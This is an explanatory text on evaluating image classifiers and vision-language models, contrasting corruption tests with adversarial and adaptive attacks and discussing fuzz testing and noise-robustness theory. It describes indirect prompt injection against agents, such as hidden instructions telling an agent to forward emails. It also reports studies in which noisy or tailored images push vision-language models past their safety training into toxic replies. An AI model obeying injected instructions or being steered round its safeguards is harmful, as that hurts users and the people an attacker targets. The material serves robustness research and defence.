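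A search can miss attacks that work, so its result is only an upper bound on robustness. If an attack fools the classifier on 40 pictures out of 100, the classifier's robustness is at most 60%, and a later attack may lower that to 20%. Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound for some models, but Carlini and colleagues point out that such a proof generally covers only the pictures someone checked, and often only a small ε. A corruption score, by contrast, can be too high or too low, and testing more pictures reduces the error.

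Searching for the worst case can be useful even where nobody expects an attack. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate search might find it quickly. And if a strong adversary cannot make the system fail within some limit, random changes within that limit are unlikely to either. This reasoning applies only to changes within the limit. Heavy fog changes most pixels by much more than the values of ε that researchers usually test, so a classifier with excellent adversarial robustness at a small ε could still fail in fog. Carlini and colleagues call such distance limits "highly limited" as a description of real threats, but defend them as a well-defined starting point, arguing that a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly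 fail against more realistic attacks too.

### Attacks that know about the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Carlini and colleagues insisted on adaptive attacks because, by 2019, other researchers had quickly broken most published defences against adversarial examples. Those defences had often done well only against standard attacks, which researchers had tuned to beat earlier defences.

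Suppose a manufacturer puts a denoising program in front of its detector. A standard attack computes its changes for the detector alone, so the denoiser removes most of them and the defence looks strong. An adaptive attacker treats the denoiser and the detector as one system and searches for changes that survive the denoising. Some defences block this search by making the calculation that guides it return useless directions, which researchers call gradient masking. The harmful inputs still exist, and an attacker can find them by sending queries, or by attacking a similar model and reusing the results. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team whose adaptive attacks got past 13 published defences.

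An attack may fail only because it was badly built, so much of the 2019 guide consists of checks on the tester's own work. Doubling the number of search steps should not reveal many more model errors. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the input should always succeed. An adversary who can change every pixel by half the full range can turn any picture solid grey, so if a model still beats guessing at that limit, the attack was faulty.

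One of these checks applies to security evaluations but not to corruption tests. In a security evaluation, allowing larger changes to a picture must never make the attack less successful, because the attacker can still choose a smaller change. If accuracy rises as the limit increases, the tester has made a mistake. In a corruption test, accuracy can rise with severity without any mistake, because each level produces a different picture and doesn't include the milder ones as options. So when some vision-language models lost less accuracy at higher severities of glass blur, that was a finding about the models.

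Distance limits do not suit every system. An agent may read a web page in which an attacker has hidden instructions. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and describe AgentDojo, which tests agents by placing such instructions in the data that tools return. *AgentNoiseBench* corrupts the same data with cut-off results and wrong facts, but an agent that can finish its task despite those faults might still obey a well-formed sentence telling it to forward someone's emails.

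### Five accuracies and several answers

Suppose a classifier scores 90%, 88%, 86%, 84% and 42% under five corruptions. Its robustness depends on who or what chooses the corruption.

If each corruption is equally likely, average accuracy is 78%. If an adversary chooses one corruption and must apply it to every image, accuracy is 42%. If the adversary can choose separately for each image, accuracy may be lower, because some images classified correctly under the worst corruption may be misclassified under another. The five scores alone do not determine how much lower. They correspond to 10, 12, 14, 16 and 58 failures per 100 images, or 110 in total. If those failures overlap as little as possible, every image fails under at least one corruption and accuracy drops to zero.

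The table compares two less extreme cases. In the first, the failures are nested, so an image that fails under one corruption also fails under all the corruptions with lower scores. In the second, failures under different corruptions are independent.

| Measure | Nested failures | Unrelated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the five corruptions | 78% | 78% |
| Images classified correctly under at least four of the five | 84% | 72% |
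| Worst single corruption | 42% | 42% |
| Worst corruption for each image | 42% | 24% |

The third row averages over the images and then takes the minimum over the corruptions. The fourth reverses the order, taking the minimum for each image and then averaging. Carlini and colleagues recommend the fourth row's order for reporting attacks, since a real adversary can treat each image differently. Most corruption benchmarks report the first row, and a few, such as *VLM-RobustBench*, also report something like the third. A tester who has kept the result for every image can calculate the fourth without further testing.

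The second row is a simple case of probabilistic robustness, which tolerates some failures. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, define it through the probability that a random change δ makes the classifier f wrong on a given picture. A picture counts as a failure only if that probability exceeds a tolerance ρ, so the quantity to keep low is

P_{(x,y)∼D} [ P_δ ( f(x+δ) ≠ y ) > ρ ]

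In the table, the tolerance ρ is 20%, or one corruption in five. The nested case scores 84%, which is better than the plain average, because 42 of the 100 images fail only under the worst corruption, and the tolerance allows that one failure. A measure that sounds stricter than an average can therefore be more lenient if the tolerance is large enough. If ρ were zero, the second row would match the fourth.

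Probabilistic robustness has a second meaning. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the term for the average chance of a correct answer under random changes within a limit, with no tolerance. They prove that this figure is never lower than adversarial robustness within the same limit, because an average is never below the minimum. Testers seldom know how the random changes are distributed, so they propose searching a set of plausible distributions for the one that gives the lowest score. If the set includes every possible distribution, one of them puts all its weight on the single worst change, and the score then equals adversarial robustness.

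Robey and colleagues argue that a classifier should be allowed to fail on a small fraction of input changes, because a few rare changes cause most of the difficulty in protecting against the worst case and guarding against them lowers accuracy elsewhere. That seems right for sensor noise, which isn't aimed at the rare bad cases. Wang and colleagues add that random changes can also represent an unsophisticated attacker who keeps trying random noise, but such an attacker may get many tries. If one random change in 1,000 fools the classifier, a single attempt almost always fails, but 1,000 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The right tolerance therefore depends on how many attempts the system allows.

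Testers also can't confirm such a tolerance exactly. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) classes a cap on the share of nearby inputs that fail as unverifiable from samples. Sampling can only provide confidence. If about 300 random changes to a picture produce no mistakes, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such changes would. That isn't much reassurance against an adversary who needs only one change that produces a mistake.

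The five scores don't measure robustness to the worst change within a distance limit. If the limit is wide enough to include all five corruptions, adversarial robustness can't exceed the figure in the last row. If it permits only tiny changes, the result might be 5% or 70%. An adaptive adversary adds another unknown, because the result then depends on the whole system, including any alarm meant to reject bad images. The tests are guaranteed to increase in difficulty from the average case to the adaptive adversary only where each set of permitted changes contains the one before it.

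### A thunderstorm in Wisconsin

Software testers have a much older example of random damage exposing security problems. One night in the autumn of 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was working from home over a telephone line when a thunderstorm put stray characters into his commands. In UW-Madison's *Foreword for Fuzz Testing Book*, written in 2008, Miller recalls being surprised that the noise crashed common programs. He set the problem as a class project and called the random input "fuzz".

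Accounts of the story differ in small details. The foreword gives the modem's speed as 1200 baud, while *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter that Miller co-wrote, gives it as 2400. UW-Madison's *Hacker Lexicon*, a popular retelling, dates the storm to 1987. The idea was not entirely new. In *fuzz testing and fuzz history*, Weinberg (2017) remembers that programmers in the 1950s routinely tested programs with punch cards taken from the trash.

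Miller, Fredriksen and So reported the project's results in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989), which a journal published in 1990. The team fed streams of random characters to 88 standard programs on several versions of the Unix operating system. Between 24% and 33% of the programs they tested on each system crashed or hung. One of the most common causes was that a program read more characters than it had reserved space for and wrote the rest over other parts of its memory.

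Corrupted input can expose security flaws. Two of the programs crashed because they used an input function that cannot check the length of what it reads. The Internet worm, which spread across many computers in November 1988, had used the same function as one of its main ways in. When input contains more characters than a program has room for, random surplus characters usually just crash the program, but an attacker who chooses them carefully may be able to take control of it.

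Another bug that Miller and colleagues found shows how a random test can lead to a tailored one. A random string crashed one version of a command program because the program interpreted part of the string as an instruction to print a number eight characters wide. Once they understood the error, they wrote a second string by hand that specified a width of 888,888,888 characters, and it made most versions of the program hang.

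Line noise does not quite fit the definition of a corruption, because a garbled command no longer has the same correct result. Fuzz testing can still use it because, like other older robustness tests, it requires only that the program not crash or hang. A pass is therefore weak evidence. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* notes that a compiler could print the Gettysburg Address in Latin and still pass. Miller and colleagues offered fuzz testing as a complement to other tests.

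Random input still finds bugs. Wilson (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, reports that when the experiment was repeated some thirty years later, 12% of the programs tested crashed or hung on Linux, 15% on MacOS and 19% on FreeBSD. But widely used modern tools don't rely on chance alone. They record which parts of a program each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach something new, and alter those further. This moves them from sampling inputs towards searching for them, which is also how an attack on a classifier differs from a corruption test.

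The comparison with trained models is limited because their mistakes usually don't come from a faulty line of code that someone can correct. When a crash exposes a missing length check in a program, a programmer can add the check and remove that weakness for accidents and attackers alike. When a classifier mislabels a noisy picture, more training on noisy pictures may reduce such mistakes without removing the other inputs that an attacker could find.

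### Damage on purpose, and damage nobody can explain

An attacker can use ordinary corruption by blinding a camera or smearing its lens. A corruption test still measures how often the system will get the picture wrong, but the results should be weighted differently. The roadside camera in the earlier example was right 60% of the time through mud, and it scored 91.5% overall only because mud was rare. If an attacker can apply mud at will, the relevant figure is 60%. The attacker can also choose when to do it, such as when fog has already weakened another sensor.

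Attackers can exploit a fallback that is safe against accidents. For example, someone can block the camera of the delivery cart that stops at every unclear image. Nobody gets hurt, and a safety test would count the stop as a success, but it is also a successful attack on availability. A hospital robot that behaves this way might need a second sensor mainly so that it can keep moving.

Evidence from real attacks suggests that crude methods are common. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the step-by-step searches of the research literature. In the second half of 2020, an identity-checking service recorded more than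 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition, with methods that included masks and deepfakes. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever evading a network intrusion detector with the calculations that guide white-box attacks. The 2026 paper describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks.

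This makes corruption tests more relevant to security than their design suggests, since many of them include blur and masking. However, the phishing study looked only at samples the detector was uncertain about, so it would have missed better attacks that made the detector confident and wrong. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to an adversary who knows nothing of the defence as an "absolute bare-minimum". The two positions are compatible, because knowing what attackers do today helps an operator decide what to fix first, while a manufacturer that claims its product is secure has to consider what attackers could do once the easy methods stop working.

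The cause of the damage is often unknown, and a car has to respond before anyone could establish whether the EU's paragraph on accidents or the one on attacks applies. The manufacturer cannot rely on an attack detector either, since Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. It therefore seems sensible to base the immediate response on how much the system can still perceive, and to investigate the cause later. The investigation still matters because cleaning the lens will not stop a vandal from coming back. Five blocked cameras at one junction in a week would suggest a vandal, or perhaps a building site, but an operator can notice this pattern only if the system records when and where it lost its view.

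Rejecting every suspicious input is a poor solution. Carlini and colleagues note that in some settings a system may refuse adversarial examples but must still classify simple noisy inputs correctly. A filter that treated each blurred eye photograph as a possible attack would look very secure, but patients in rural Thailand would have to make more long journeys to a specialist.

### Running both kinds of test

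Carlini and colleagues recommend corruption tests as a side check for any defence that claims to improve robustness in general. They suggest rotating and shifting images, applying the common corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich, and adding increasing amounts of random noise. They too warn developers not to train on these tests. Random noise can also test the attack, which needs improvement if thousands of random changes within the limit cause a mistake that it missed.

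*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 229 image classifiers trained with 13 methods on seven image datasets. It reports each model's clean accuracy, accuracy under four common attacks, chance of a correct answer under random changes, and training time. Training on adversarial examples usually improved results under both attacks and random changes, with some loss of clean accuracy. Both kinds of change stay within a small distance of the original picture, which makes the two scores easier to compare than an attack score and a fog score, but also means that they don't show how well any of these models would work in fog.

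RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers that academic researchers launched in 2020, has separate leaderboards for small tailored changes and for common corruptions. Zhang and colleagues overlook the corruption leaderboard when they describe earlier benchmarks as exclusively adversarial. Governments have built similar toolkits. In 2022, Singapore launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit whose checks include robustness. The US Defense Department's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability has supported separate software tools for natural degradation and for adversarial attacks.

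Separate scores for corruption and attacks don't measure how a system performs when the two are combined. An attacker can wait for fog, and a change too small to fool a detector on a clear day might be enough when visibility is already poor. To test this, an evaluator would corrupt the pictures first and then search for the worst further change within a limit, repeating the search at each severity. This would produce one security evaluation curve for each kind of weather.

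Vassilev and colleagues also recommend that researchers evaluating defences measure accuracy, adversarial robustness and other properties together and plot them against each other, because a defence often improves one property while worsening another. They concede that this requires more resources, and that there may be no overall best defence if one performs better in clear conditions and another performs better under attack.

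## What corruption robustness reveals about resistance to attack

Corruption tests take much less work than adaptive attacks, so it would be useful if their results predicted resistance to attack. There is a mathematical reason to expect a connection for random noise, and tests on image classifiers mostly find one. The relationship is often reversed for fog and low contrast, where models trained to resist attacks tend to do worse than ordinary models.

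### One error set, two measurements

A picture with n pixel values is a point in n-dimensional space. For pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, n is 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels with three values each). A classifier's error set is all the points in this space that it misclassifies. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that corruption tests and attacks both measure this set. A noise test estimates how often random noise moves a picture into the set, and an attack looks for the point in the set closest to the original picture.

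Image classifiers' error rates on pictures with random noise added imply that there are errors about as close to clean pictures as the adversarial examples attackers had found. Ford and colleagues therefore thought adversarial examples needed less explanation than it seemed. Many researchers at the time had found it surprising that a classifier could be right about one picture and wrong about another that looked identical.

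The argument is exact for a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat. Take a clean picture x₀ that the classifier gets right, and add to each pixel value an independent random amount from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let μ be the share of these noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and d the distance from x₀ to the boundary. The error set is the half-space beyond the boundary.

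Noise that runs parallel to the boundary can't cross it, so only the component pointing straight at the boundary matters. That component also has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. A noisy copy is an error when this component exceeds d, which gives

μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for the distance gives the half-space relation

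d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. It is negative whenever μ is below one half, so d is positive.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a linear classifier gets 1% of noisy copies of x₀ wrong at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is about 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23, from x₀. A typical noisy copy is σ√n = 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54, from x₀, which is more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. The gap comes from the large number of dimensions. With only three, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 from x₀, closer than the nearest error.

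Each value in an ordinary image file has a range of 255 brightness steps. Noise at σ = 0.1 typically moves each value by about 25 steps. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the picture, moves each value by about one step. Nobody would notice this change, but it is enough to produce an error if it is in the right direction.

Reducing the error rate in noise increases this distance only slowly:

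| Share of noisy copies misclassified (σ = 0.1) | Distance to nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.48 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.60 |

Cutting a classifier's error rate in noise from 1% to one in a million would make it 10,000 times as reliable there, but an attacker would need a change only about twice as large. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million, a tester would have to run about three million noisy copies of a single picture without a mistake. Ford and colleagues calculate that even in very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be 5.0 away. On ImageNet, changes smaller than that are almost imperceptible.

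### A bound that holds for any classifier

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues also use an older theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for an error set of any shape. Let μ again be the share of noisy copies of x₀ that fall in the error set, and suppose it is below one half. Let ε* be the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error. Then

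ε* ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

and the two sides are equal when the error set is a half-space. In the example with 1% errors, at least half of the noisy copies must lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the classifier. A flat boundary is the most favourable case, and any other shape brings errors at least as close to the typical noisy picture.

However, the theorem applies to the distance from noisy pictures to the nearest error, not to the distance from the clean picture. These distances can be very different. For example, an artificial classifier could be wrong about exactly those pictures that are more than 5.71 from the clean picture, x₀. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all noisy copies lie between 5.3 and 5.8 from x₀, and about 1% lie beyond 5.71. A typical noisy copy is then about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean picture is 5.71 away from any. A real classifier is unlikely to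 behave like this, but only measurements can rule it out.

Ford and colleagues therefore measured several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used a standard attack to search for the nearest error. Most results lay close to the half-space relation. The largest deviation came from a network trained to resist attacks, whose errors were further away than the relation predicts. For all five networks they compared, the distance from noisy pictures to the nearest error was also close to the theoretical limit, so it could not have been much larger unless the networks made fewer mistakes in noise.

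Each plotted point was the median of 50 pictures, so single pictures fit the relation less closely. In one example, an ImageNet network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08, from which the relation predicts an error about 0.25 away. An attack aimed at the poodle label found an error at 0.19, and an attack that could aim for any wrong label found one at 0.024. Counting other wrong labels would have raised the error rate in noise somewhat, but the rate would have to be 38% for the relation to predict an error that close. An attacker who can choose among pictures can exploit such exceptions, so a good average fit gives a defender only limited assurance.

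### Training for one and testing the other

If noise errors and adversarial examples come from the same set, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues compared versions of the same CIFAR-10 network. One was trained normally, and another was trained on pictures with random noise of varying strength, up to σ = 0.1, added. A third had adversarial training, in which an automatic attack alters the pictures throughout training and the model learns to classify the altered versions correctly. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, averaged over five severities.

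| | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corruptions except Gaussian noise | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 | 81.5 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | 71.6 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Low contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |

The noise results are good evidence for the shared error set. Adversarial training uses changes tailored to the model, yet it improved accuracy on random noise by 15 to 24 percentage points. Noise training also made the network harder to attack, though less than adversarial training did.

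Adversarial training and noise training reduced accuracy on fog and low contrast, however. At the highest severity of fog, the ordinary network was 76.6% accurate, compared with 44.2% for the adversarially trained network and 38.0% for the noise-trained one. A developer who compared only the overall scores would have picked the noise-trained network, which misclassifies most pictures in heavy fog. Training with noise up to σ = 0.4 lowered even the overall score, to 74.7%.

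Noise training had similar effects on an ImageNet network, raising average accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6% but lowering accuracy in fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. The experiment also exposed a problem with ImageNet-C, whose published images are JPEG files and therefore contain compression damage as well as the intended corruption. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network classified 57% of images correctly when Ford and colleagues applied the noise themselves, but only 10% when they used the published files. A person can hardly see the difference between the two versions, but their results are not comparable.

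Training on noisy pictures also does not eliminate errors on them. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training pictures but only 77.5% on unseen ones. Even at σ = 0.1, a network trained and tested with the same noise misclassified at least one in a thousand noisy copies for about 40% of test pictures. By the half-space relation, each of those pictures has a misclassified point within a distance of about 0.31.

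### Why fog goes the other way

Fog and noise change different kinds of detail in a picture. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) studied this difference in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, using the Fourier transform, which represents a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves carry broad differences in brightness, such as a dark road under a pale sky, and high-frequency waves carry edges and fine texture. Fog and low contrast mostly change the low frequencies. Random noise changes all frequencies equally, which makes it a high-frequency corruption compared with natural pictures. Many kinds of blur mainly remove high frequencies.

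Yin and colleagues tested which waves each model was sensitive to by adding one wave at a time, always at the same strength, to 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The ordinary network made many mistakes at every frequency except the lowest. Noise training and adversarial training both made it much more accurate at high frequencies and a little less accurate at the lowest ones. When the researchers added stronger random noise only at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many mistakes as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network.

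They also measured how much of each corruption is high-frequency, using the ratio

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

where X is a picture, C(X) is its corrupted version and H is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. Across the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the higher this ratio, the more noise training and adversarial training tended to help, and at the low end they did harm. A model with a filter in front of it that removed fine detail had the same pattern of gains and losses, without any noise or attacks in its training. This suggests that both methods work largely by teaching a model to ignore fine detail and depend more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog disturbs.

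Models that ignore fine detail lose information that can be surprisingly useful for classification. ImageNet models trained and tested on high-frequency detail that people can barely see reached over 50% accuracy.

Frequency doesn't fully explain robustness. Yin and colleagues created random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. Training a network on this noise lowered its accuracy in fog from 96.1% to 90.9% at the lowest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest. According to *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021), random changes to the low frequencies destroy the natural statistics of an image. Real fog presumably combines its waves in an orderly way that random noise doesn't reproduce.

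AutoAugment, the best of the training methods they compared, helped on nearly all the corruptions. It applies a varied mix of alterations to the training pictures. Its developers chose that mix to improve accuracy on clean pictures rather than either kind of robustness.

Adversarial changes to an ordinary network's inputs are mostly high-frequency, but adversarial training shifts them towards low frequencies. An attacker can therefore exploit the same dependence on broad patterns that makes adversarially trained models worse in fog.

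### Handwritten digits

On handwritten digits, adversarial training did not help even with noise. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, applied 15 corruptions, including fog, glass blur, spatter and zigzag lines, to MNIST, a standard set of small black-and-white digits. An ordinary network got 99.2% of the clean digits right and 91.2% of the corrupted ones. They also tested five models that used four published defences against adversarial examples, and all five did worse than the ordinary network on the corrupted digits. The three with adversarial training made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many mistakes, getting about one corrupted digit in five wrong.

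The likely reason is a shortcut that works only for images like those in MNIST, where nearly all pixels are close to pure black or pure white. A model can remove an attacker's small changes by rounding every pixel to the nearer of the two. Other researchers had found that one of the adversarially trained models does something like this. Rounding doesn't help when a corruption turns a black pixel white, and it can make a mild change in brightness worse by pushing grey pixels over the threshold.

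Ford and colleagues had tested the same model and found that it was 78.2% accurate in Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. With noise that replaced some pixels, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%. They treat the model as a special case because its error set does not resemble a half-space. The model is still a counterexample to the idea that resistance to attack always brings resistance to noise, although the attacks in question allow only small changes to each pixel.

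MNIST-C also shows how little robustness may transfer between corruptions. Mu and Gilmer trained a network on 30 of 31 corruptions and tested it on the remaining one. On average, this raised accuracy only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Since training on 30 corruptions barely helped with another, it is unlikely to help much with attacks.

### Attack-resistant image encoders in 2026

The 2019 experiments used small classifiers that are now mainly of historical interest, but the problem with fog has persisted in much larger models. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) worked with LLaVA, an openly available vision-language model whose image encoder converts a picture into numbers that its language model can use. They replaced the usual encoder, CLIP, with adversarially trained versions. FARE⁴ is a CLIP encoder that had adversarial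 training only at the end, while AdvXLCLIP-L had it from the start, on a very large collection of captioned pictures.

Both encoders made the model harder to attack. With CLIP, its score for captioning photographs fell from 121.3 to 1.6 under the strongest attack. With FARE⁴ it fell from 108.7 to 17.9, and with AdvXLCLIP-L from 120.3 to 53.1. On corrupted photographs, the researchers measured what share of the captioning score each model lost between the lowest and highest severity:

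| | CLIP | FARE⁴ | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 61% |
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 95% |
| Defocus blur | 27% | 61% | 47% |
| Glass blur | 59% | 70% | 52% |
| Gaussian noise | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 3% |

In fog and low contrast, ordinary CLIP lost a smaller share of its score than any of the four attack-resistant encoders on captioning and on both question-answering tests. Malik and colleagues describe AdvXLCLIP-L and a related encoder as more robust than the other attack-resistant ones on every type of corruption, but their tables contain exceptions, including low contrast.

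The noise results are less consistent than in 2019. Under Gaussian noise, FARE⁴ lost a larger share of its score than ordinary CLIP did, while AdvXLCLIP-L lost a slightly smaller share. Whether adversarial training helps with noise therefore seems to depend on its scale and kind. These percentages also leave out whatever a model has already lost at the lowest severity.

The losses were smaller when the models answered questions about pictures than when they described them. In fog, for example, CLIP lost 8% on one of the question sets and FARE⁴ lost 21%. The models may be able to answer some of those questions without the picture, whereas a caption depends entirely on it.

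### Noise and safety training

Developers train vision-language models to give useful replies and avoid harmful ones. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) report that plain random noise can weaken both kinds of training. They tested three openly available models on clean pictures and on pictures with Gaussian noise of about a tenth of the pixel range. To measure helpfulness, they asked the models a set of questions about pictures and had GPT-4 grade the answers. To measure safety, they attached a picture to each of 1,200 text prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, then counted the replies that an automatic classifier rated as toxic.

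They then briefly trained each model further on 4,467 general examples, to preserve helpfulness, and 2,000 safety examples, adding noise to most of the training images.

| | Toxic replies, clean | Toxic replies, noisy | Helpfulness, clean | Helpfulness, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 50.5% | 57.2% | 59.9 | 54.4 |
| after extra training | 29.9% | 34.5% | 56.2 | 52.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 57.7% | 60.1% | 33.0 | 31.3 |
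| after extra training | 43.6% | 42.3% | 30.3 | 29.8 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 34.8% | 44.1% | 26.7 | 24.0 |
| after extra training | 16.0% | 16.5% | 26.9 | 27.3 |

Noise made all three original models less helpful and more toxic. Wang and colleagues call the share of toxic replies an attack success rate, but the noise was not tailored to any model, so by the usual definitions this is a corruption test. Unlike most corruption tests, which count wrong answers, it counts harmful replies to prompts that don't depend on the picture.

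The increases vary widely. MiniGPT-4's rate on clean pictures was 34.8% (±1.6 points), so its 9.3-point rise is well outside the normal variation between runs, but LLaVA's 2.4-point rise may not be. Four newer models had the same problem to different degrees. With similar noise, the toxic share rose by 1.0 point for LLaMA-3.2-Vision and 7.6 points for InternVL2.5. With noise more than twice as strong, the rises were 3.1 and 10.1 points. None of these models is recent, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current commercial systems.

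The extra training nearly eliminated the effect of noise on toxicity in MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, and reduced it from 6.7 to 4.6 points in InternVL2. It also made two of the models somewhat less helpful on clean pictures. Most of the fall in toxicity also appears on clean pictures, so it probably comes from the safety examples and not from the noise. But the added noise does seem to have helped the safety training work on noisy pictures. After InternVL2 was trained on an earlier safety dataset, whose standard recipe adds no noise, its toxic share fell to 27.7% on clean pictures but was 39.9% on noisy ones. A developer who tested only with clean pictures would have overestimated how much safer that model had become.

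### Using noise to check a defence

Noise tests can also expose a defence that relies on gradient masking, because they don't use the calculation that such a defence disrupts.

Suppose a developer claims that a defence has doubled the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.46. If the half-space relation holds, the error rate at σ = 0.1 should have fallen from 1% to about two in a million. If a tester runs 1,000 noisy copies and still gets about ten mistakes, there is good reason to think that the nearest error has not moved and that the attack has stopped finding it.

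Ford and colleagues ran this check on several published ImageNet defences, including ones that compressed the picture, removed noise from it or randomly resized it. Other researchers had already broken these defences and shown that they relied on gradient masking. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test could have given reason to doubt them before publication. But a poor result doesn't prove that a defence is ineffective, since the digit classifier that rounds its pixels resists small changes and still does badly in noise.

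A good result in noise proves much less. The error set can include a tiny region very close to a clean image that random noise would almost never hit in 3,072 dimensions but a search could find. The isoperimetric inequality doesn't rule this out, because it limits how far away the nearest error can be, but not how close. The panda may be an example, since it had an error ten times closer than expected from its noise results.

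The models that Wang and colleagues trained with noise show how large the gap can be. They also tested them with pictures that an attacker had tailored to draw out toxic replies:

| Toxic replies after extra training | Random noise | Tailored change |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 34.5% | 70.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 16.5% | 53.7% |

Noise had come to have almost no effect on MiniGPT-4, yet tailored pictures more than tripled its share of toxic replies, so judging its security by the noise test would have been a serious mistake.

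Noise tolerance can still be useful as part of a defence. Wang and colleagues put a cleaning step in front of each model, using an image generator to add noise to the input image and then remove most of it. What remained of the attacker's change looked much like random noise, which the models had been trained to handle. Under attack, the toxic share of MiniGPT-4's outputs fell from 53.7% to 13.6%. Without the extra training, the same cleaning step reduced it only to about 45%, close to the original model's rate in plain noise.

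These attacks were apparently not designed to survive the cleaning, so the result is not evidence of security against an adaptive attacker. Malik and colleagues defended ordinary CLIP by adding random noise to incoming pictures. The noise disrupted the attacker's tailored changes and restored much of the model's performance, even when the attacker expected noise and averaged over many noisy versions. But they say this protection also does not extend to a fully adaptive attacker with complete knowledge of the system.

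## Where corruption testing falls short as a safety measure

A corruption test can be useful for safety if it predicts how a system will cope with the bad inputs it meets in ordinary use, even if it doesn't predict resistance to attack. Some critics doubt that corruption tests can predict this, arguing that artificial damage differs too much from real damage, or that models do well only because they trained on something similar. Others object that a single average is a poor measure of risk, or that a good score mainly reflects a model's capability, and capable systems can also do harm.

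### Artificial damage and real photographs

A natural distribution shift arises without anyone altering the pictures, for example when a different photographer takes them. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions to find out whether models that cope with artificial changes also cope with natural ones. One natural test set was ImageNetV2, which other researchers built by repeating ImageNet's procedure with new photographs. All 78 models with ordinary training did worse on it than on the original pictures.

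More accurate models usually do better on the new pictures too, so Taori and colleagues measured what they call effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the original test set, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted-set accuracy expected from acc₁, based on the 78 ordinary models. If models with 80% accuracy on ImageNet typically score 69% on the new set, one that scores 71% has an effective robustness of two percentage points.

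Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For effective robustness to attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Several models had gained a lot on corrupted images but little or nothing on new photographs.

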